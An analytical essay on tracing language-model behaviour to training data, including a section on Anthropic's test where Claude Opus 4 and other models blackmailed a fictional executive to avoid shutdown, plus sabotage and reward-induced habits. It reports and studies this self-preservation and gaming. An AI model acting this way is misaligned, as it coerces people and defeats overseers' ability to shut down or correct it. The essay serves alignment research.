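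Keyness also needs a suitable reference corpus. If an analyst compares a new model's answers with its predecessor's, a habit that both models share will not stand out. A comparison with human writing on the same subjects, or with answers from before the suspected reward came into use, would reveal it.

Somebody still has to read the words in context. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Goblins are also easy to notice because the word is rare and funny. The effects of a reward that slightly favoured flattery, or one side of a political dispute, would be harder to notice because they would appear in ordinary words that nobody thinks to count.

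Research on dialects also uses model-written text. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) adapts the matched-guise method to housing decisions and adds two Nigerian varieties of English. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, and two native speakers checked them. The researchers acknowledge that the sentences reflect what a model has learned about these varieties. If such text gets onto the web unlabelled, later corpora will contain a model's approximation of Nigerian Pidgin alongside Pidgin written by Nigerians.

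### Blackmail in tests of Claude

Unlike the goblins, blackmail is a serious alignment failure. In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, a model handles email for a fictional company. The emails show that an executive is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in up to 96% of runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) gives similar rates for other developers' models: 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

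In May 2026 Anthropic attributed Claude's blackmail threats to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a post on X quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had traced the behaviour to science fiction. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical account, more cautiously says that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction stories.

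Anthropic attributes the behaviour to pretraining, and specifically to stories about evil AI in the pretraining text. These two claims need separate evidence.

### The evidence that blackmail came from pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes of Claude's blackmail. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have encouraged it by accident, or training in other skills might have done so. Alternatively, post-training might have left a gap, so that the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining when it met an unfamiliar situation. They conclude that this gap largely caused the behaviour.

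Claude 4's alignment training consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools, such as an email account, so it had little practice at behaving well as an agent. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that a scaled-down version of the company's post-training, run on a smaller model, slightly lowered the rate of misbehaviour and then made no further difference. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as one would expect if post-training had attached good behaviour mainly to the character called Claude.

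The high rates for other developers' models are also evidence against the explanation that this was an accident peculiar to Anthropic. The evidence isn't conclusive, because those developers may have made similar mistakes in post-training.

The evidence against Anthropic's alignment training as the cause of the blackmail is good, but the evidence against training in other skills is weaker. The scaled-down run concentrated on alignment data, and later reinforcement learning experiments used tasks that target harmful behaviour. Neither reproduced the full range of coding and agent tasks on which developers train a model like Claude 4. If some of those tasks rewarded reaching a goal by any available means, these experiments would probably have missed it.

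### The evidence that stories about evil AI caused it

Kutasov and colleagues report no document-level evidence for the second claim. They do not describe searching the corpus for stories about treacherous AIs, estimating which texts made the blackmail more likely, or training a model without such stories. Their evidence is that new training text reduced the behaviour.

| Added training text | What the test measured | Before | After |
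|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | Average of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | The same average | 22% | 3% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | The same average | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, and stories about well-behaved AIs | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

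The constitution is Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. In one set of experiments, adding about 12,000 model-written stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories described difficult everyday conversations and narrated how an AI character coped with criticism or set boundaries. None were about blackmail. The researchers say they don't know which features of the stories mattered.

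These results show that fiction can change how a model behaves, but not that fiction caused the original problem, because a successful remedy doesn't necessarily reveal the cause. The examples of advice worked at least as well, although they contain no stories and no AI in danger, and it is implausible that Claude blackmailed Kyle because it had seen too few people ask for advice.

Other texts could have taught the same behaviour. Thrillers and crime reports often describe people who resort to blackmail when cornered, and the test supplies a secret and a deadline, as a thriller would. One sample of reasoning that Kutasov and colleagues reprint refers to the model's goal of serving American interests and to using the affair as leverage, which sounds more like a political thriller than HAL 9000. A single sample proves little, but a corpus linguist could compare hundreds of such transcripts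 with fiction about rebellious machines, fiction about human blackmailers, and research papers that warn about AI.

OpenAI's result on blackmail and the filtering experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* both make Anthropic's explanation more credible, but the experiment's filter removed research and news along with the stories.

Anthropic didn't need to know the source of the blackmail to fix it. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. Knowing the source matters more for failures that nobody has tested for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmailed anyone after training on situations like the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. A developer should look for other things machines do in stories about evil AI if those stories were the source, or for other things desperate people do if the source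 was human blackmailers.

### Influence functions

Document-level evidence could come from influence functions, a method from statistics. They estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly more. In its simplest form,

influence = gₐᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

Here gₐ is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters, giving the change in the log-probability of the answer for a small increase in that parameter. The list g_d gives the same for the document. If moving the parameters in the same direction raises both log-probabilities, learning the document makes the answer more likely. H, the Hessian, measures how quickly the loss over all the training data rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

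In an example model with two parameters, the answer's list is (2, 1), document A's is (1, 0) and document B's is (0, 3). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 2 for A and 3 for B, which ranks B higher. But if the rest of the corpus constrains the second parameter ten times as strongly as the first, B's influence falls to 0.3 while A's stays at 2.

In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Among the answers they studied was an AI assistant's objection to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages mostly shared words with the exchange, while in the largest model they shared themes with it, such as survival and machines with human emotions. The blackmail case lacks this kind of evidence, although the evidence here concerns an older model that only objected in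 words.

The method has serious limits. The Hessian of a large model is far too big to calculate, so researchers approximate it, and they usually score only a sample of the corpus. The formula estimates the effect of a tiny change in one document's weight. Removing a whole genre is a much larger change, and its effect may differ from the sum of the scores of its individual texts. Grosse's team also studied models before post-training, whereas the Claude model that blackmailed Kyle had already been through it. Finally, the method produces a ranked list of passages, and somebody has to recognise them as coming from a novel, a film review or a safety paper.

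### OLMoTrace

The Allen Institute for AI released a simpler tool in 2025, OLMoTrace, which looks for passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data. To make this fast, the institute built an index that sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. The program can then look up a phrase in trillions of tokens without reading through them all.

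For each point in the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of tokens that occurs in the corpus. It keeps the runs made up of the rarest tokens, because long strings of common words match by chance. It then retrieves documents that contain those runs and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. The process takes seconds. OLMoTrace's developers warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer.

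With an open corpus, a search like this would show where a model could have learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". It is much less useful for explaining why a model writes blackmail, because a threat to an invented executive about an invented affair will share few long phrases with any novel, even if the model learned to write it from a thousand novels.

Exact matching can also fail when the answer looks copied. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes models that completed passages word for word even after researchers filtered exact matches out of the training data. One model completed a genealogy website's questions about the McSweeney family crest, probably because the site repeats the same questions for every surname. Completion tests, including the one Snoswell and colleagues used, are therefore weaker evidence that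 a model was trained on a particular page.

Neither tool can identify missing text, the usual explanation for glitch tokens, or a reward like the one that favoured goblins. Both also need access to the training data, so outsiders can't use them on Claude, but Anthropic could. It could rank pretraining documents by their influence on the blackmail message and have readers sort the top few hundred into stories about AI, thrillers about people, safety research and news. It could then train several models, each without one of these kinds of text, and test which still threaten Kyle.

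## Who does alignment research, and who reads the data

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic's alignment team includes anyone trained to rank those documents. There appears to be no published census of alignment teams by discipline. The available evidence comes from surveys of volunteers, counts of conference papers, job advertisements and the author lists of particular studies.

Such evidence could show that few corpus linguists or archivists work in alignment. Saying there is a shortage of them is a stronger claim, because it implies that useful work goes undone for lack of people who could do it.

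### Surveys of alignment researchers

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. The three, who work at the technology company AE Studio, recruited almost everyone through a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers. They measured respondents' personality, morals and politics in some detail, but none of their seven main findings concerns what the respondents had studied. More than 55% of respondents agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary, though they expected their colleagues to be lukewarm about the idea.

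In written answers, respondents suggested cognitive psychology, neuroscience, behavioural science, game theory, law, sociology, ethics and philosophy. One complained that the computer scientists who dominate the field don't know much about human nature. The survey team's summary of these suggestions doesn't mention linguistics or archival science. Respondents may have seen no need for them, or may not have thought to ask for skills they had never seen anyone use.

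One critic, who quit the questionnaire partway through, expected it to attract mainly junior people with time to spare. The survey team replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. These figures are good evidence that the respondents were working researchers, but they don't show that the respondents were typical of the teams at large developers. The field has also changed a great deal since 2024.

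A more recent survey comes closer to a census. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) questioned 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, recruited mainly through one conference. Thirty-two gave their main area as technical, 26 as sociotechnical (which covers psychology, social science and research on how people use computers), 25 as governance and 10 as philosophy or ethical theory. The survey also asked for each person's specific discipline, but the paper reports only these four areas, and a linguist could be in either of the first two. Only seven of the 93 worked in industry, where developers train the leading models.

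Bo and colleagues investigated why safety researchers so rarely study people directly, through interviews, experiments or fieldwork. They told participants that research on existing datasets produced by people did not count, so even a survey about neglected human evidence mostly left out the study of what people have written. The one exception was a method that participants rated, tracking linguistic diversity in social media posts over time, which is corpus linguistics, though the survey didn't call it that.

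The answers still help explain why alignment researchers might neglect corpora. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants rated lack of time (2.6) and lack of funding (2.3) as the biggest obstacles to studying people. One interviewee had to abandon an experiment estimated to cost $300,000 after losing a grant, while another put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000. Reading a corpus is much closer to the computational work, since there are no participants to recruit or pay, so cost is a poor explanation for not doing it.

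Unfamiliarity with the methods is a better explanation. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about methods as an obstacle at 1.9, while sociotechnical researchers rated it at 0.87. One interviewee blamed an "obsession with scaling" for the resistance to studies of only ten people. A corpus linguist who proposed to read 400 pages out of a billion would probably meet the same resistance, although a random sample of that size is enough for many purposes.

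Most respondents to *Expert Survey* (2025), which covered research priorities in AI reliability and security, came from machine learning and computer science. But the survey deliberately asked technical questions, so it is weak evidence about alignment as a whole.

### Safety research and ethics research

People with corpus expertise may be publishing where alignment researchers don't look. Much of the critical work on datasets comes from AI ethics, which studies current harms such as discrimination. For example, Jo and Gebru presented their paper on what machine learning can learn from archives at a conference on fairness and accountability.

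Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far apart the AI safety and AI ethics research communities are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. A language model then discarded papers that matched a term by accident. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 contained only ethics terms, and 609 contained both.

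They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. They also found that 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author were connected within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the researchers assigned the labels at random.

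The separation is real, but some of the figures exaggerate it. About half of the 4,564 authors had used terms from both fields, whether in the same paper or in different ones. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the communities. But the figure was 86.4% when labels were assigned at random, so nearly all of this concentration comes from a general pattern in co-authorship, in which a few people write with many others.

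The study is also a rather indirect test of whether alignment lacks corpus expertise. It doesn't count papers on datasets separately, and some of those appear at language processing conferences, labelled as neither safety nor ethics. It also leaves out preprints, company reports and blog posts, including the original LessWrong post on glitch tokens, OpenAI's account of the goblins and Anthropic's work on blackmail. A co-authorship network would also miss a safety researcher who reads papers by ethics researchers but never writes one with them.

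### Is data work still low in status?

In 2021 Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google published *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, a title taken from one of their interviews. They spoke to 53 people building AI systems in India, East and West Africa, and the United States, for uses such as detecting cancer, allocating loans and catching poachers. They found that 92% had experienced what they call a data cascade, in which an early problem with the data causes worse problems later, often after the system is in use.

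Interviewees said that new models brought publications and recognition, while collecting and checking data brought little of either. Many had learned machine learning on clean datasets that somebody else had prepared. They often did not know enough about medicine or agriculture to tell whether a record was right, and they called in experts late, usually to fix a problem.

Some data work now has very high status at the leading developers. OpenAI's *RE/RS, Data Understanding* (2026), an advertisement for a research engineer or scientist, offers $445,000 to $555,000 a year plus equity and describes curating pretraining data as a core research problem. OpenAI's *RE/RS, Data Understanding (MM)* offers the same salary for similar work on images, audio and video. It requires a strong record of new ideas in machine learning and lists thoughtfulness about privacy, provenance and data quality under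 "nice to have".

The job also includes measuring whether changes to a dataset improve the model's performance. So the old complaint no longer holds for people who select and transform data to make models more capable. It may still hold for people who want to know who wrote the data and why, because better answers don't necessarily raise test scores.

Cohere's job advertisement *Data Annotation Specialist Simplified Chinese Mandarin* is for independent contractors, whose hours and pay vary with the company's needs. A fluent reader of Chinese might recognise a government slogan in a chatbot's answer, but an annotator paid by the hour to complete set tasks has little reason to report it. The same is almost certainly true of many other people who read text for a living.

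### What the job advertisements show

AI companies hire from the humanities. The University of Richmond's *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (2026) summarises an Economist article reporting that developers sometimes offer philosophy students jobs before they graduate. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026), a list on a news site for philosophers, names four at Anthropic and five at Google DeepMind. In July it added Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character".

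These philosophers mostly work on how a model should reason and behave. Companies also recruit specialists in particular dangers. According to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse of its models, including analysts who know about explosives, nuclear weapons or financial scams. Developers are evidently willing to hire people from outside computer science when they see a use for them, so if they don't hire corpus linguists, the reason is unlikely to be a general prejudice against other disciplines.

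OpenAI listed 724 open jobs in early July 2026, including a 3D printing technician, an economist and a travel manager. None of the job titles contained the word "linguist", "librarian" or "archivist". The alignment team was advertising for five kinds of researcher, in subjects such as oversight and training.

That is weaker evidence than it seems. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) point out in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that advertisements describe the jobs a company wants to fill, not the people it already has. They found that only 7% of OpenAI's openings in March were in research. If that was still true in July, the list contained about 50 research jobs. Even if one in 20 such jobs were meant for a linguist, a list of 50 would include no linguist jobs about 8% of the time. A linguist could also apply for a job titled "Researcher".

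Companies that supply developers with data and staff do advertise for linguists. Surge AI, which lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among its partners, is seeking an *Analytical Linguist* to help create language datasets. Spectraforce's *AI Linguist* (2026) is an eight-month evaluation and annotation post in Mountain View, California. Denain and Hutcheson note that most large developers outsource data labelling or hire for it out of public view, although xAI was openly advertising 27 such jobs.

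So a good deal of linguistic knowledge probably reaches the models through people the developers don't employ. But they mostly write new examples or judge a model's answers. These advertisements don't offer linguists work studying the pretraining corpus, which contains the Chinese newspapers and the stories about rebellious machines.

The closest match at OpenAI, *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*, is a job for people with model expertise. The listing describes a team that wants to find out when unsafe behaviour emerges during training and to make base models safer by changing pretraining and midtraining, so someone on the team has to decide which text to change.

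### Why calls for social scientists are about something else

Alignment researchers have been asking for help from other disciplines for years. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, argued that training a model on human judgements requires knowing when those judgements are reliable. They focused on debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Models in 2019 could not argue well enough to test the method, so Irving and Askell suggested experiments in which people played the debaters as well as the judge. They wanted social scientists to design these experiments and to find out which people made good judges.

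Irving also co-wrote a more recent version of the argument from the UK AI Security Institute, *AI alignment is a human problem*, with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and two others. The paper identifies five weaknesses in human supervision. People's judgements are biased and depend on context, their values conflict, their attention is limited, they find it hard to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and they can't check work beyond their own expertise. The paper proposes a remedy that draws on the cognitive and social sciences. Three of the five people who wrote a related text, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, belong to psychology departments.

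Neither proposal calls for corpus expertise. Suppose a model says the factory from the earlier example has cut its emissions, and a person paid to compare answers prefers that answer to a more doubtful one. A psychologist would ask whether the person was tired or impressed by the confident tone, while an archivist would ask where the model got the claim and find thirteen websites that all took it from one press office. Better judges might learn to mark down overconfident answers, but they still wouldn't know that the thirteen sites share a source.

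The two kinds of knowledge overlap in places. Voudouris and colleagues include data curation among the training stages that depend on human judgement, and someone has to judge which pages count as good examples for a quality filter. A psychologist could measure how consistently people make that choice, and a sociolinguist could predict whose writing they will reject. If a company hired only the psychologist, its judges could be very consistent and still all reject the same dialect.

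### Corpora made by linguists, historians and volunteers

Some people with corpus expertise do build training data, mostly in open projects. The largest was BigScience, a workshop that the company Hugging Face coordinated in 2021 and 2022. It built the ROOTS corpus and a language model called BLOOM. Participants had backgrounds in linguistics, anthropology, philosophy and law as well as computer science. Volunteers chose and documented the sources that make up 62% of ROOTS. The rest came from the web collection OSCAR, using filters that fluent speakers of each language helped set.

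Two newer corpora use public-domain or openly licensed text. The French company Pleias led the work on Common Corpus, which holds about two trillion tokens, many from old newspapers and books that libraries have digitised. Pierre-Carl Langlais, a co-founder of the company, wrote a doctoral thesis on stock market reporting in nineteenth-century French newspapers. Catherine Arnett, another of the corpus's authors, has a doctorate in linguistics.

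The other is the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that the non-profit EleutherAI assembled with several universities and companies. Most of its authors are machine learning researchers, but one, Sebastian Majstorovic, is a digital historian. He helped found a volunteer project that copied the websites of Ukrainian museums and libraries after Russia's 2022 invasion, in case the servers were destroyed.

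These projects show that such people are available and can work with engineers on very large corpora. But BigScience was mainly about open, multilingual research, and the other two were mainly about copyright. None was meant to make a model less deceptive or less likely to seek power, so they are no evidence that having a historian on the team improves alignment. The experts also mostly used their knowledge to choose sources before training, whereas explaining a finished model's behaviour would mean working backwards from its answers to those sources.

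### Who worked on the main cases

Corpus expertise might also be found in the best-known attempts to connect training text with behaviour. The table is based on the authors' affiliations and, where public, their fields.

| Case | Who did the work | Could they see the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state media and chatbots' answers | Mostly sociologists and political scientists | No |
| Prejudice against African American English | Three linguists, two of them computational, and a computer scientist | Not for most of the models |
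| GPT-3's quality filter and school newspapers | Computational linguists and two political scientists | No, but they rebuilt the filter |
| The word list that filtered C4 | Computational linguists and other computer scientists | Yes |
| Models trained on one register at a time | Linguists and computer scientists at the University of Turku | Yes |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | AI safety and machine learning researchers | Yes |
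| Glitch tokens | Two alignment researchers, then Reddit users and gamers | No |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | A chemist, a software engineer and readers of a news site, then university researchers | No |
| ChatGPT's goblins | OpenAI staff | Yes |
| Claude's blackmail | Anthropic staff | Yes |

Social scientists, or linguists who are not primarily engineers, took part in four of the ten cases. In each of those four, a central idea came from their fields: the government's newspaper scripts, the matched-guise method, language ideology and register. This supports the view that these fields contribute ideas that engineers would not easily have come up with. None of the ten cases has an archivist among its named authors.

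In the cases that involve a commercial model, only the developer's employees had access to the training data, so outsiders with knowledge from other fields worked without it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported searching its pretraining text.

Ten cases are too few to measure a shortage, and they are not a random sample. People who write about training data tend to choose examples where outside knowledge helped, and researchers rarely publish their failures to find a cause in the data. Affiliation is also a poor guide to what someone knows. Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote Anthropic's paper on blackmail, used to be an astrophysicist, and one of his colleagues may well have studied literature.

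### Could engineers manage without them?

Engineers can learn the methods. A competent programmer needs an afternoon to implement keyness and perhaps a week to understand when its results are misleading. OpenAI's staff compared word frequencies across personalities without needing a corpus linguist to suggest it. Models can do much of the reading, and they may become good enough at sociolinguistics to suggest what to look for.

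Occasional outside help is enough for some problems. Kreutzer and colleagues found volunteers for about 70 languages, and the Slovak audit needed one native speaker. A developer can also wait for sociologists to publish a list of scripted articles and then search its corpus for them. Outside help works well once somebody has asked the right question, but less well for problems nobody at the company has thought of, because a consultant usually answers the question in the contract.

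A lack of specialists can't fully explain why some of the most useful checks are missing from the published work, because they would take little work or money. Hofmann's team included a sociolinguist and still didn't report counting the parodies in C4, and Anthropic could have paid a few graduate students to look for the source of the blackmail. Perhaps the researchers had more urgent work. On present evidence, a lack of demand for corpus expertise explains the missing checks at least as well as a lack of supply.

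Hiring would then achieve little by itself. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports that some critics regard the recruitment of philosophers as "ethics-washing", a way to look responsible. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which researchers add human participants to a study for show. A company could likewise hire a linguist for show. Suppose the linguist discovers that a filter removes most sermons and dialect poetry. If the company measures success only by science and coding tests, restoring these texts won't change the scores, and the engineers will have no reason to change the filter.

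To make a difference, the linguist would need permission to search the corpus, a say in which behaviours the company tests, and enough computing time to train small models with and without the text being studied. An eight-month annotation contract almost certainly would not provide all of these, but a job on OpenAI's Pretraining Safety team might, since the team's purpose is to change what models learn in pretraining.
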